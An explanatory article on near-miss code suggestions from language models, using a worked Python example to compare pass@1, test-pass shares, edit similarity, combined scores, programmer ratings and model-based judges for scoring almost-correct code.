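# Near-miss code generation: almost-correct suggestions and what they cost or save programmers

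## What an almost-correct code suggestion is

In code generation, a near miss is code from a language model that does not do what the programmer asked but would after a small, local change. A condition may be missing from an `if`, a loop may stop one step early, or a function may compute the right number but output it incorrectly. Such code can fail every test, just as useless code can, but a programmer who spots the fault can keep nearly all of it.

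Programmers encounter near misses in completion tools, editor features that propose code at the cursor. The best known is GitHub Copilot. GitHub, which hosts software projects, opened it to testers in June 2021 and began selling it a year later. Newer products can hand a whole task to an agent, a model that edits files and runs tests before it delivers anything, but in October 2025 GitHub's *The road to better completions* still described completion as the most widely used Copilot feature.

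### From the cursor to the suggestion

*Taking Flight with Copilot*, by Bird, Ford and colleagues, describes the first version of Copilot as having two parts, a language model and an editor extension that queries the model and displays its output. While the programmer types, the extension keeps sending requests, and the answers arrive within fractions of a second. Each request contains a prompt, which is the text the model is to continue.

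A language model works in tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a run of spaces. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a likely one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until it reaches a stopping point such as the end of the function. GitHub (2023) quotes one of its researchers, John Berryman, who calls the model "just a document completion model" and describes prompt writing as building a document whose continuation is the code the customer wants. An ordinary completion tool displays that code without running it first. The likely continuation is often correct, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that it is.

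Copilot's prompt at first included only the code before the cursor. A technique called fill-in-the-middle let it include the code after the cursor as well, according to GitHub's *How GitHub Copilot is getting better at understanding your code* (2023). The same team also added matching passages from other open files, which raised the rate at which users accepted suggestions by a relative 5%. Programmers can also describe what they want in a plain-language comment, and Copilot can propose code to do it, according to GitHub's documentation.

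The suggestion appears at the cursor as dimmed "ghost text". The programmer can accept it, accept part of it, or keep typing, according to the Visual Studio Code manual (*Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code*). Accepted code becomes ordinary text in the file, which the programmer can edit. A model can generate several candidates for the same request, but in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced the model behind the first Copilot, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) reasoned that an autocomplete tool should show only one so as not to overwhelm the user. The programmer usually judges that suggestion by reading it.

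### One task, three functions

Suppose the request is "print the sum of the positive even numbers in a list", and the programmer has typed the header `def sum_even(nums):`. This Python function is correct:

```python
def sum_even(nums):
    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0 and n > 0:
            total += n
    print(total)
```

The `%` operator gives the remainder of a division, so `n % 2 == 0` is true only for even numbers. The loop adds up the positive even numbers, and the last line prints the result.

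Near miss A has a different last line:

```python
def sum_even(nums):
    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0 and n > 0:
            total += n
    return total
```

Near miss B prints its result but lacks the condition that `n` be positive:

```python
def sum_even(nums):
    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
    print(total)
```

A strong 2026 model would rarely get such a small task wrong. The example is short so that readers can see each fault in full. The same two mistakes are much easier to miss in a longer function.

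The standard way to find them is a unit test, a small program that runs code on a set input and checks the result. Because the task asks for printed output, a test of `sum_even` has to capture what the function prints and compare it with the expected text. Three such tests give these results:

| Input | Expected output | Near miss A prints | Near miss B prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[1, 2, 3, 4]` | 6 | nothing | 6 |
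| `[7, 9]` | 0 | nothing | 0 |
| `[-4, 2, 5]` | 2 | nothing | -2 |

Near miss A fails every test, although its arithmetic is right for every possible list. Near miss B has a logic error but fails only the last test. If that test were deleted, or if no list in the suite contained a negative even number, B would pass every test. It would still be a near miss, because the standard is what the programmer asked for, and tests check that for only some inputs.

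Test suites with very few tests let some wrong code through. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) introduced a collection of 10,000 programming problems and checked by hand some solutions that had passed very short suites. The solutions came from GPT-Neo 2.7B, a small open model of the time. Of the 12 that had passed a suite of two tests, 8 were wrong, as was 1 of the 6 that had passed three tests. These cases were a tiny share of all the problems, and most suites in the collection are far longer.

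The usual main score for code models, pass@1, is the share of tasks for which a single generated solution passes all the unit tests. Chen and colleagues computed it on HumanEval, their set of 164 hand-written Python tasks with an average of 7.7 tests each. They generated 200 solutions per task because using only one would make the score noisy. For each task, they calculated the fraction of solutions that passed every test, then averaged these fractions over all tasks to get pass@1. Their largest model, Codex with 12 billion parameters, scored 28.8%.

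A solution that passes six of seven tests scores zero in this calculation. Near miss A scores zero on any suite that checks printed output. Near miss B scores zero or one, depending on whether the tests include negative numbers.

### Returning and printing

The function in A works out the sum but prints it instead of returning it, which may hardly look like a fault to someone who does not program. `return` gives a value back to the code that called the function, which can then store it, compare it or add to it. It does not display anything on the screen. `print` writes text to standard output, which normally appears in the terminal. A Python function that prints and has no `return` statement returns `None`, Python's marker for "no value".

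When the line `x = sum_even([2, 4])` runs, the correct function prints 6 and leaves `x` as `None`, while near miss A prints nothing and sets `x` to 6. A programmer who tries both functions at Python's interactive prompt may see no difference, because the prompt displays the value of any expression the user types, so a returned 6 looks just like a printed one.

Which function passes also depends on the kind of test, and either function would be right for some programmer. If the tests compared the returned value, with lines such as `assert sum_even([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 6`, near miss A would pass every test and the correct function would pass none.

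### Why a model writes one for the other

The request is part of the cause. Strictly, "print the sum" means the function should print the sum, but people also write "output", "show" or "give" when they only mean that a function should produce an answer. A header with a name and a parameter also looks like the start of a function that returns something.

Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Substance Beats Style*, measured how much the verb in a prompt matters. They took 953 descriptions of simple functions that beginning students had written for a code model, replaced the students' word for "return" with other words, and generated 200 functions from each version with two sizes of Meta's open model Llama 3.1. Every task required the function to return a value. Their regression estimates show that using "print" cut the odds of passing to about one eighteenth for the smaller model and one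 sixteenth for the larger. "Display" lowered the odds less, and "output" and "produce" made no reliable difference.

Models respond to an explicit "print", so a request as plain as the one for `sum_even` should produce the right ending most of the time. But when the verb was vaguer and a function header was present, Llama's code evidently still returned values. A programmer who wants printed output but writes "output the sum" will therefore likely get near miss A.

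The rest of the cause is the code the model was trained on. A model continues text the way similar texts continued in its training data, so the more common ending is more likely. One HumanEval task, which resembles `sum_even`, gives the instruction to "return" the sum of the odd elements in even positions of a list. The other sample tasks that Chen and colleagues print also require returned values. Most problems in APPS, the collection from Hendrycks and colleagues, instead require a complete program that reads its input as text and prints its answer. Chen and colleagues note that this contrasts with the main training data of Codex.

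Both teams gave the model information about the expected format. Hendrycks and colleagues sorted the APPS problems into a "call-based" format, where the answer is the function's return value, and a "standard input" format, where the program prints it, and named the format in every prompt. Chen and colleagues, whose model, Codex, had no special training on APPS, added one example of input and output to each task as a formatting hint. Even so, Codex solved only about 4% of the introductory problems at the first attempt. These problems are also harder than HumanEval's, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

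Both formats are still in use. LiveCodeBench, a newer benchmark, mixes them, and the prompts reproduced in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) specify for each problem whether the model should print the output or supply a function without calling it. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids the mixture by converting every task to printed output. Unlike evaluators, programmers who type a half-line comment above a function usually don't state the format.

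The opposite confusion also occurs. *CodeInsight* (Beau and Crabbé, 2024) tested three open models on short programming requests adapted from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The tests expected functions to return values, but one model, Mistral 7B, ended its functions with `print` in a quarter of cases. Adding the sentence "Return the Result." to each request raised its pass@1 from 4.7% to 10.1%, while the other two models gained a few points or less. A longer instruction at the start of the prompt also asked for the result to be returned, but it barely helped Mistral and made one of the other models worse. Even with the shorter instruction, Mistral failed about nine tasks in ten, so the output format was only one of its problems.

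*Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (July 2026) suggests that a task description alone still leaves some requirements unclear to recent models. The paper compares prompts with and without expected outputs on MBPP+, a set of short Python tasks. Qwen3.5 passed 66.2% of tasks from the description alone, 68.6% when the prompt also listed example inputs, and 76.1% when it gave the correct outputs for those inputs. All five models tested did better with the outputs than with the inputs alone, though the benefit was less consistent on an extended version of HumanEval. An expected output can clear up many ambiguities at once, so the gain does not specifically measure confusion between printing and returning a result.

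People make the same mistake while learning. In *Catalogs of C and Python Antipatterns by CS1 Students*, Bosse, Wiese and colleagues (2021) examined 2,233 submissions from an introductory course at the University of São Paulo and found seven cases of confusion between returning and printing, all in C. One exercise asked for a program that prints 1 if the first of two numbers is smaller and 0 otherwise. Two students returned the value instead of printing it. One corrected the mistake on the next submission, while the other took until the fourth. The error was not common, but its simple fix can take a beginner several tries to find.

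### A zero for code that is nearly right

Some evaluators repair almost-correct code themselves before scoring it. *CodeGen* (2022), which presents a family of open code models, includes a benchmark whose final instruction always asks the model to print the result. If the generated code has no `print` statement, the scoring program inserts one before running it. A program that lacks only that statement can therefore pass, though it would fail under plain pass@1.

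*Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value of AI-Pair Programmers* (Dibia, Fourney and colleagues, 2022) criticizes pass/fail scoring for giving no partial credit and ignoring the effort a repair would take. Its example is a generated function that should decide whether two words are anagrams. The function checks that the words have the same length and that each letter of the first occurs somewhere in the second, so it wrongly accepts "aab" and "abb". It fails its tests, but programmers still judged it useful.

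Near miss A is even simpler. A programmer who sees the fault can fix it in seconds by replacing `return total` with `print(total)`, yet the function scores zero on pass@1, the same as an empty file. How much credit should it get, and how could an evaluator distinguish it from a failure that has to be rewritten from scratch?

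## Telling a near miss from a wrong solution

An evaluator can tell near miss A from a hopeless function by running the code, locating the fault, repairing it within the model's own approach, and measuring how much had to change. This requires a person or tool that can complete the repair, whereas pass@1 requires only a set of tests.

An evaluator who runs the code can trace a fault from the line where it crashed or from an input that gave a wrong output. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Where Do Large Language Models Fail When Generating Code?*, sorted the failures of six models by hand. They spotted some faults by comparing the code with a correct solution, but for many others they had to step through the failing tests in a debugger. Labelling the 557 wrong solutions took 328 person-hours, or about 35 minutes each.

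This is also the time to check that the code is really wrong. In *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 243 failed attempts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 to resolve issues in open-source projects. In some of them, the model's patch (its set of code changes) was correct but failed the tests because of a superficial difference or a hidden constraint.

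The repair has to follow the model's own approach because most tasks have many correct solutions. This function is just as correct as the loop version of `sum_even`:

```python
def sum_even(nums):
    print(sum(n for n in nums if n % 2 == 0 and n > 0))
```

Near miss A is one line away from working, but it looks far off when compared with this function. Their lengths alone differ by 50 characters, and turning one into the other takes more than 50 single-character changes. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote a correct version of the model's own approach in 17 cases where it differed from the reference solution's, and measured against that version.

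A second model can do the repair, but it may change more lines than necessary and make the fault look bigger than it is. Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, took wrong programs from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and paired each with the fix its programmer later submitted. They told three OpenAI models to fix the same programs by changing as few lines as possible, and scored every fix by how many lines it shared with the wrong program. Where the programmer's own fix scored at least 0.9, GPT-5.1's fixes scored on average 83% as high as the programmer's, and the smaller GPT-5 nano's scored 64% as high. A prompt tuned to preserve more code raised GPT-5.1's figure to 93%, but reduced the share of these problems it solved from 95% to 90%. An evaluator who uses such repairs should at least undo each change in turn and see whether the code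 still passes.

### Measuring the repair

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. The same count means more in a short function than in a long one, so edit similarity puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

edit similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer text)

The loop version of `sum_even` has 125 characters, counting spaces and line breaks. To repair A, a programmer changes `return total` to `print(total)`. Turning `return` and the space after it into `print(` takes 7 edits, and adding the closing parenthesis takes one more, so A's similarity is 1 − 8/125 = 0.936. B lacks the text ` and n > 0`, which is 10 characters including the leading space, so its similarity is 1 − 10/125 = 0.92.

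Researchers in automatic program repair also count the places a fix touches. A single-line fault needs a change to one line. A single-hunk fault needs changes to several adjacent lines, called a hunk, and a multi-hunk fault needs changes in two or more separate places. A and B are both single-line faults.

The score that Stoica and colleagues used is also based on lines. It divides the number of lines two versions share by the total number of shared, deleted and added lines. Repairing A leaves five lines alone, deletes one and adds one, so A scores 5/7, or 0.71. B gets the same score. These scores are much lower than their edit similarity, so a threshold chosen for one measure doesn't work for the other.

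For comparison, here is a function that nobody would call nearly right:

```python
def sum_even(nums):
    print(0)
```

| Function | Edits to repair | Edit similarity | Line score | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss A | 8 | 0.936 | 0.71 | 0 of 3 |
| Near miss B | 10 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 2 of 3 |
| Only `print(0)` | 94 | 0.248 | 0.14 | 1 of 3 |

The `print(0)` function ranks last by a wide margin on the edit counts and both similarity scores. It ranks ahead of A on the tests, because the right output for `[7, 9]` happens to be 0. It would also count as a single-hunk fault, since all the missing code belongs in one place. A single-hunk repair can therefore be two lines or a whole function body.

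Character counts can also mislead, because they measure typing and not the work of finding the fault. One HumanEval task is to count the sentences that start with the word "I". GPT-4's solution checked whether each sentence started with the letter, so it would also count a sentence beginning with "It". Adding one space inside the quotation marks fixes it, an edit distance of 1, but Wang and colleagues point out that a programmer has to understand the task well to see that. Conversely, different variable names increase the distance from a reference solution without making the code worse.

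### Why passed tests do not measure closeness

Real failures behave like the invented `print(0)` function. Another HumanEval task is to check whether a number is the product of three primes. InCoder, the weakest of the six models in the 2024 study, produced `a < 100 and a % 3 == 0`, which has almost nothing to do with the task but gives the right result for 5, 10 and 30. Solutions that lacked several steps also often passed some tests, but an undefined name, which can be a one-word fault, usually crashed the code and made it fail every test.

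The share of tests a solution passes gives some indication of where its fault is. Among the solutions with a fault in an `if` statement, 82% failed only some of their tests, probably because the model got one condition wrong and the rest of the code right. An evaluator who sees a partial pass has good reason to check the conditions first.

Some near misses pass every test. Wang and colleagues found 19 such solutions among the 557 wrong ones, and only by checking manually. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects, and examined 100 patches that had passed the old tests but failed the new ones. It attributed 47% to logic errors and 35% to incomplete fixes.

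*Accepted but Wrong* (2026) covers programs that models repaired after a library changed. It tried two kinds of check on 297 wrong programs that it classes as hard: one input taken from the library's release notes, and a set of inputs written by a language model. Only 10 programs passed both. Their faults were slightly wrong constants and checks that covered too many cases, which only test values close to the documented limit can catch. Similarly, only a list with a negative even number exposes near miss B. Tests remove crashes and wildly wrong code first, so near misses probably make up a larger share of the wrong code that passes a good suite than of the wrong code that fails it.

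### What 557 wrong solutions had wrong with them

Wang and colleagues gave the 164 HumanEval tasks to CodeGen-16B, InCoder-1.3B, SantaCoder, StarCoder, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all released between March 2022 and May 2023. They labelled each wrong solution by the cause of the fault and by its location.

The 13 types of cause, called semantic characteristics, include a missing condition, an incorrect condition, a wrong constant, an undefined name, an infinite loop, one or more missing steps, and code that goes in the wrong direction altogether. The 14 types of location, called syntactic characteristics, include an `if` statement, a loop, a `return` statement, the arguments of a function call, and a whole block of code. Near miss A has its fault in the `return` statement, and near miss B lacks a condition in an `if` statement.

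A "syntactic" error here need not break the rules of the language. In their survey *Large Language Models for Code Generation*, Huynh and Lin (2025) seem to misread the missing and incorrect blocks as a sign that models struggle with basic code structure. They also describe a later study by Dou and colleagues of seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, in which actual syntax errors made up less than 10% of the total.

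Most lists of error types also come from a single language, usually Python, according to *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026). That paper analyses 86,726 errors by seven models in four compiled languages, but it counts only code that failed to compile or crashed. It therefore excludes functions like A and B, which run but give the wrong result.

The 2024 results suggest that failed code often needs more than a small fix. The most common causes were incorrect conditions and code that went in the wrong direction, and over 40% of the fault locations were entire blocks that were missing or incorrect. SantaCoder had the highest share of single-line faults, at 35%, so at least 65% of every model's faults spanned more than one line. The median edit distance from correct code was around or above 100 for all six models.

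The paper also reports that 84.21% of wrong solutions were more than 50 edits from correct code and 52.63% were more than 200 edits away, but neither figure can be a percentage of the 557 solutions. For example, 469 solutions would be 84.20% and 470 would be 84.38%. The figures do match 16 and 10 out of 19, which is also the number of wrong solutions that passed every test, but the paper does not connect the percentages to those solutions. The second figure also fits poorly with the medians, because the overall median would be above 200 if more than half of all the solutions had needed over 200 edits. The medians and the split by lines are safer to quote.

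Even the medians probably overstate how much typing a repair would take. Except for the 17 solutions with a rewritten target, the distances are measured to HumanEval's own reference solution, so they include differences in variable names and style that a repair would not need to change.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed less often than the other models, but their failures had larger median distances, probably because they got the easy tasks right. For all six models, failed tasks had longer descriptions and longer correct solutions than passed tasks, and a longer solution has more characters that can differ. There is also little evidence on GPT-4, which produced only 18 wrong solutions. The larger models made relatively more errors in constants and arithmetic, which can be very small faults, and their failures were spread more evenly over single-line, single-hunk and multi-hunk faults. A model with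 a larger median distance can therefore still produce a fair number of near misses.

### Copilot's bugs and students' bugs

A study of the early Copilot found more favourable results. In *GitHub Copilot AI pair programmer*, Moradi Dakhel, Majdinasab and colleagues (2022) collected 50 Copilot solutions, ten at a time, for each of five assignments from a Python course. They compared the wrong solutions with equal-sized samples of wrong student submissions.

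A program called Refactory did the repairs. It finds the correct solution whose structure is closest to the wrong program, then tries to make the wrong program pass the tests by modifying blocks of its code. The researchers recorded how often this worked, how many seconds it took and the relative patch size, which is the number of changes to the wrong program's syntax tree divided by the size of that tree. A syntax tree shows how a program's statements and expressions nest inside one another.

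| Average over five tasks | Copilot | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions repaired | 95% | 89% |
| Repair time | 4.94 s | 6.48 s |
| Relative patch size | 0.33 | 0.35 |

On average, the tool repaired a larger share of Copilot's code than of the students', and did so faster. But on two of the five tasks it repaired a larger share of the students' code, and on two tasks Copilot's code needed larger patches. Copilot also tended to repeat itself across attempts, so its wrong solutions contained fewer distinct bugs than their number suggests. The repair times are the tool's running times and don't show how long a person would take.

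The clearest near misses came from a task that asked for a list of people sorted with the oldest first. Copilot used the default order, youngest first, in 92% of its suggestions. Adding one argument, `reverse=True`, to Python's `sort` reverses the order. The repair tool fixed every wrong Copilot solution to this task, with an average patch size of 0.15. When the researchers replaced "older people are at the front" with "descending order" in the request, the share of correct solutions rose from 14% to 79%.

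At first sight this contradicts the HumanEval results, but the two studies measured different things. The 2024 medians are absolute numbers of characters, while the patch sizes are relative to the length of the program. An average patch of 0.33 is not small. In a 300-character function, changing a third of the text would take about 100 edits, which is close to the medians for HumanEval. (Tree changes and character edits are not the same unit, so this is only a rough conversion.)

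The repair targets also differed. Refactory looks for the nearest correct program, whereas most of the HumanEval distances are measured to one fixed reference, regardless of how the model approached the task. The assignments were also few and simple, and repair is easier for a tool that works from existing correct solutions than for a programmer who has none. Finally, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues asked whether Copilot's bugs were easier to fix than students' bugs. They could be easier to fix and still, in most cases, require changes too large for the code to count as a near miss.

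### Fault size in newer models

Strong models now get most short tasks right, so recent failure analyses have largely moved to harder tasks. Most record the type of fault or its location, but few measure the repair.

*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives a strict count of near misses from a small model, with about half a billion parameters. It examines 940 of the model's programs that failed HumanEval, MBPP or their extended versions. Only 4 were within four tokens of the reference solution, and 12, or 1.3%, were within eight. As the paper notes, a program may be closer to some other correct solution, so the true share of small faults is higher. It would have to be many times higher for near misses to be the usual kind of failure for a model of this size.

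The evidence is mixed on whether larger models make different kinds of errors. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compares seven models on HumanEval and finds that most failed solutions ran but gave wrong answers. The stronger models failed less often but had the same mix of error types. *FrontierOR* (2026), which tests programs for large optimization problems, finds that the most common type of error varied between models. For several, including Claude Opus 4.6 at 39.1%, it was missing or wrong constraints. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, it was implementation errors, such as undefined variables and invalid array accesses, at 34.6% and 32.0%. Many of those could be quick to fix, but the categories don't show how large each error was.

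For patches to existing projects, researchers often check whether the model edited the right place. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), about 60% of failed patches on SWE-bench Verified changed the same file as the human fix. Jiang and colleagues found that their three models were best at locating the fault and worst at working out the fix. At that stage, the models often produced partial fixes, but also destructive rewrites.

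*BC-Bench* (2026) allows a rough estimate of how many failures might be near misses. GitHub Copilot running Claude Opus 4.6 failed 176 of 505 trials at fixing bugs in AL, a language for business software. In 78 of the failures, it reached the right region of the code but made the wrong fix. Of those fixes, 36 (about a fifth of all failures) were incomplete, for instance because they left out an edge case. Some would need more than a small addition, while some of the 34 fixes with wrong business logic may have had only one wrong condition.

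The size of the human fix doesn't show how much work it would take to repair the model's code. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) describes 12 tasks that no agent solved, even though the human fixes were simple. The best agents found the right file every time, but in most cases they treated a symptom of the bug instead of its cause. One bug in the plotting library Matplotlib doubled a figure's resolution setting when a program reloaded the figure. The human fix changed three lines in the code that saves the figure. An agent instead changed four files of display code, and someone repairing that patch would have to discard most of it.

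*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement. The researchers, a different team from the one behind the HumanEval study, ran two DeepSeek and two Qwen models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, and got 188 failed patches. For each patch, they wrote a further edit that made it pass, the repair step described above. They then searched the model's written reasoning for false statements behind the defects. One false statement was that a forum's reserved tags were case-sensitive, so the patch still let an ordinary user create the reserved tag "locked" by typing it in capitals.

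When the researchers corrected one such statement just before the model submitted its patch, the model fixed the linked defect in 89% of cases. The median revision was 13 lines, compared with 101 lines in the original patch. Yet correcting every such statement they had found fixed only 22 of the 188 failed patches (11.7%), largely because other defects remained. Individual faults in these patches were often small, but patches with only one small fault were much less common.

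The newer model in each family solved more tasks, and corrections fixed a smaller share of its failures than of the older model's (11.1% against 15.8% for DeepSeek, and 7.7% against 10.7% for Qwen). These percentages are based on three to nine fixed patches per model, so the difference could be chance, but it is in the same direction as the GPT-4 result from 2024.

The 11.7% is not the share of near misses, because a rescued patch may have needed a large revision, and the method does not catch small faults that arose during editing and left no false statement in the reasoning. For example, one Qwen patch failed to build because its header listed 77 lines for a block of 81, which cut off the end of a file.

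## Scoring code that fails its tests

An evaluator who wants to give near miss A partial credit can count the tests it passes, compare it with a correct solution, combine the two, or have another model grade it. A's score ranges from 0 to 0.94, depending on the method.

### Counting the tests passed

The simplest way to give partial credit is to score a solution by the share of tests it passes. *CodeEval* (2026), a benchmark for code models, does this, so a solution that passes 7 of 10 tests scores 0.7. On the three tests for `sum_even`, near miss B scores 0.67, the function that only prints 0 scores 0.33, and A scores 0, although it needs the smallest repair.

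The share depends on how many of the chosen tests reach the fault. Ten more lists without negative even numbers would raise B's score from 0.67 to 0.92 and leave A's at 0.

A score of zero still provides some information. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024), an earlier version of the HumanEval failure study by Wang and colleagues, found that solutions that failed every test contained meaningless code more often than solutions that passed some. An evaluator could roughly sort thousands of failures by the share of tests passed, if someone also checks the zeros for format faults like A's.

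### Comparing with a correct solution

Edit similarity puts A and B above 0.9, but only because the comparison is with a correct version of the same loop. Suppose a model writes this instead:

```python
def sum_even(nums):
    return sum(n for n in nums if n % 2 == 0 and n > 0)
```

This function has the same fault as A, and the same 8 edits repair it. Its similarity to its repaired version is 0.89, but its similarity to the much longer loop is below 0.6.

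Similarity measures can even score faulty code above correct code. *CodeJudge* (Tong and Zhang, 2024) gives an example in which the task is to alphabetize the letters within each word of a sentence. A faulty function sorts the letters but doesn't join them back into a word. A correct function uses an explicit loop where the reference solution has one compact expression. All eight similarity measures in the paper's comparison scored the faulty function higher. On BLEU, which counts the short token sequences two texts share, the faulty function scored 0.779 and the correct one 0.231.

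Running the tests first solves part of this problem, since code that passes can get full marks whatever it looks like. But code that fails still scores too low if it takes a different approach from the reference.

### What programmers found useful

Partial credit only makes sense if programmers get something out of failed code. Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2023) asked programmers whether they do. Their paper, *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, is the published version of the preprint with the anagram example. The team recruited 49 professional programmers at a large technology company and dropped three who had answered unusually fast and done worse than chance. The remaining 46 each rated 12 outputs, for a total of 552 ratings of 290 different outputs. Most outputs got two ratings, which the researchers averaged.

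The outputs came from three versions of Codex and two CodeGen models, which had each attempted the same 60 HumanEval problems. For every output, a programmer saw the task, its unit tests, the reference solution and the generated code, and answered three questions on five-point scales:

- **Accuracy:** do the two pieces of code behave the same? The programmers answered this before learning which one a model had written.
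- **Value:** how useful would the generated code be as a starting point?
- **Effort:** how much work would it take to turn the generated code into a correct solution similar to the reference? A score of 5 meant no effort.

Programmers' ratings of the code's value correlated 0.94 with their ratings of how easy it was to fix and 0.87 with their ratings of its accuracy. (A correlation of 1 means two ratings rise in perfect proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relation.) The confidence intervals do not overlap, so perceived value was more closely related to ease of fixing than to accuracy.

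Of the 213 outputs that failed their tests, 90 (42%) got an average value of at least 3, or "somewhat useful". Of the 77 that passed, only 2 fell below that. The test results were therefore a reliable guide to usefulness only when the code passed.

The researchers then compared the ratings with scores that software can compute without a human. Their correlation table gives these figures:

| Automatic score | Value | Low effort | Accuracy |
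|---|---|---|---|
| Passes all tests | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Edit similarity | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| BLEU | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Combined score | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Edit similarity tracked the effort ratings less well than a plain pass or fail did, even though it is supposed to measure repair work. This is presumably because passing code needs no repair, even if it looks little like the reference.

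Similarity was more useful for judging code that failed its tests. Failed code with below-median similarity mostly got low value ratings, so low similarity was a good way to filter out useless code. Failed code with above-median similarity got ratings across the whole scale, so high similarity was not enough to identify the useful failures.

### The combined score

The combined score in the last row of that table gives full marks to code that passes and uses similarity to grade the rest:

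combined score = min(1, PASS + edit similarity)

PASS is 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise, and the minimum stops passing code from scoring above 1. The correlation with value rises from 0.61 for passing alone to 0.70. Applied to `sum_even`, with the loop as the reference, the formula gives:

| Function | Share of tests passed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss A | 0 | 0.936 |
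| Near miss B | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| One expression, with `return` | 0 | below 0.6 |
| Only `print(0)` | 0.33 | 0.248 |

A and B now score close to full marks. In the paper's similar opening example, a counting function failed its tests but needed only an absolute value added, and its edit similarity was 0.93. Wrong code that passes every test scores 1, so gaps in the tests also affect the score. The `print(0)` function gets a quarter of the marks, largely because it repeats the header.

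The combined score can mislead when averaged over many tasks. Suppose one model solves 30% of tasks and its failures average 0.9 similarity, while another solves 70% and its failures average 0.3. The first model's combined score is 0.93 and the second's is 0.79, though most programmers would rather have the second. Dibia and colleagues recommend the combined score for choosing which model to deploy and the separate scores for diagnosing a model's faults, but this example suggests that the separate scores should also inform the choice of model.

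Real models can also write code that is closer to the reference than another model's but passes the tests less often. *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,800 completion tasks modelled on logs of how developers use completion tools. On the tasks about complex syntax, DeepSeek V4 Pro's code was slightly closer to the reference than GPT-5.5's (0.71 against 0.67 on a token-based measure), but it passed the tests 32.4% of the time, compared with 51.4% for GPT-5.5's.

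### How far to trust the ratings

The 42% figure probably overstates how often failed code is useful in general. Dibia and colleagues wanted to study cases where tests and similarity disagree, but the two agreed on about 70% of their largest model's outputs. The team therefore drew equal numbers of problems from three groups: passing code with low similarity, failing code with high similarity, and cases of agreement. This overrepresents failures that closely resemble the reference, which programmers tend to find useful. A random sample of failures would probably also have shown a smaller gain from the combined score.

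The programmers also had the correct solution in front of them and could compare it with the generated code to see where that code went wrong, so their effort ratings leave out most of the work of finding the fault. A programmer working in an editor has no reference solution and may not know that there is a fault at all. For example, near miss B looks finished to anyone who doesn't think of negative numbers.

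Nobody in the study used the code. Each programmer rated its value and immediately afterwards the effort of fixing it, so some of the 0.94 correlation between the two ratings may come from a single overall impression. The value ratings were fairly consistent. Two programmers who rated the same output gave the same score half the time and were within one point of each other three quarters of the time. But 59% of the participants had never used an AI programming assistant and may have misjudged what one would save them.

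HumanEval functions are also short and self-contained, and a missing condition is easy to add to a ten-line function. In a large project, the same fault may depend on code in several other files, and neither the ratings nor the edit counts account for that.

The study is still good evidence for the narrower point that failing programs differ widely in value and a pass/fail score does not capture the difference. It does not establish that a score of 0.93 means 93% of the work is done.

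### Using a model as the judge

A model can grade code without tests or a reference solution. In Tong and Zhang's method, the model gets a list of eight kinds of fault and is asked to report any it finds. The code starts with 100 points and loses 5 for a small fault, such as an unhandled edge case, 50 for a logic error, and 100 for an undefined name or unfinished code. Some faults, including a missing import, carry no penalty. The final score is the remaining points divided by 100, with a minimum of zero.

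This method gave the faulty letter-sorting function 0.50 and an empty function 0. Near miss A would probably get 0.50 too. Near miss B would get 0.95 if the judge treated negative numbers as an edge case and 0.50 if it called the missing condition a logic error, even though the code and the repair would be the same.

The penalties also reflect how badly the code fails, not how much work it would take to fix. Code with a misspelled variable name scores zero even if the fix is one letter, while code with a logic error loses 50 points whether the repair is one character or half the function. Tong and Zhang chose these amounts because they worked best on 32 HumanEval tasks.

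Even so, the scores matched human ratings reasonably well on CoNaLa, a set of 472 Python requests from Stack Overflow. Experienced developers had rated the generated code from 0 to 4 for usefulness. With GPT-3.5 as the judge and no reference solution, the method's rank correlation with those ratings was 0.54, compared with 0.50 for the best similarity measure and 0.47 for asking GPT-3.5 whether the code was correct. With the stronger Llama 3 70B, the correlation rose to 0.63 for the method and 0.58 for the direct question, so the choice of judge mattered at least as much as the list of faults. Showing the judge a reference solution made the results worse, perhaps because it then marked code down for looking different.

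A judge that never runs the code may score a near miss too highly, and some of the *DevBench* results suggest this. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored completions out of 10 for relevance and helpfulness. It gave Mistral Medium 3.5 an average of 9.22 and GPT-5.5 an average of 6.11, although Mistral's code passed the tests less often (32.1% of the time, compared with 43.5% for GPT-5.5).

But those averages may have another cause. In C#, Mistral's completions passed no tests and had 0.00 similarity to the reference, yet the judge gave them 9.26. Good C# code would share at least a few tokens with the reference, so the judge may not have scored the same text as the other two measures.

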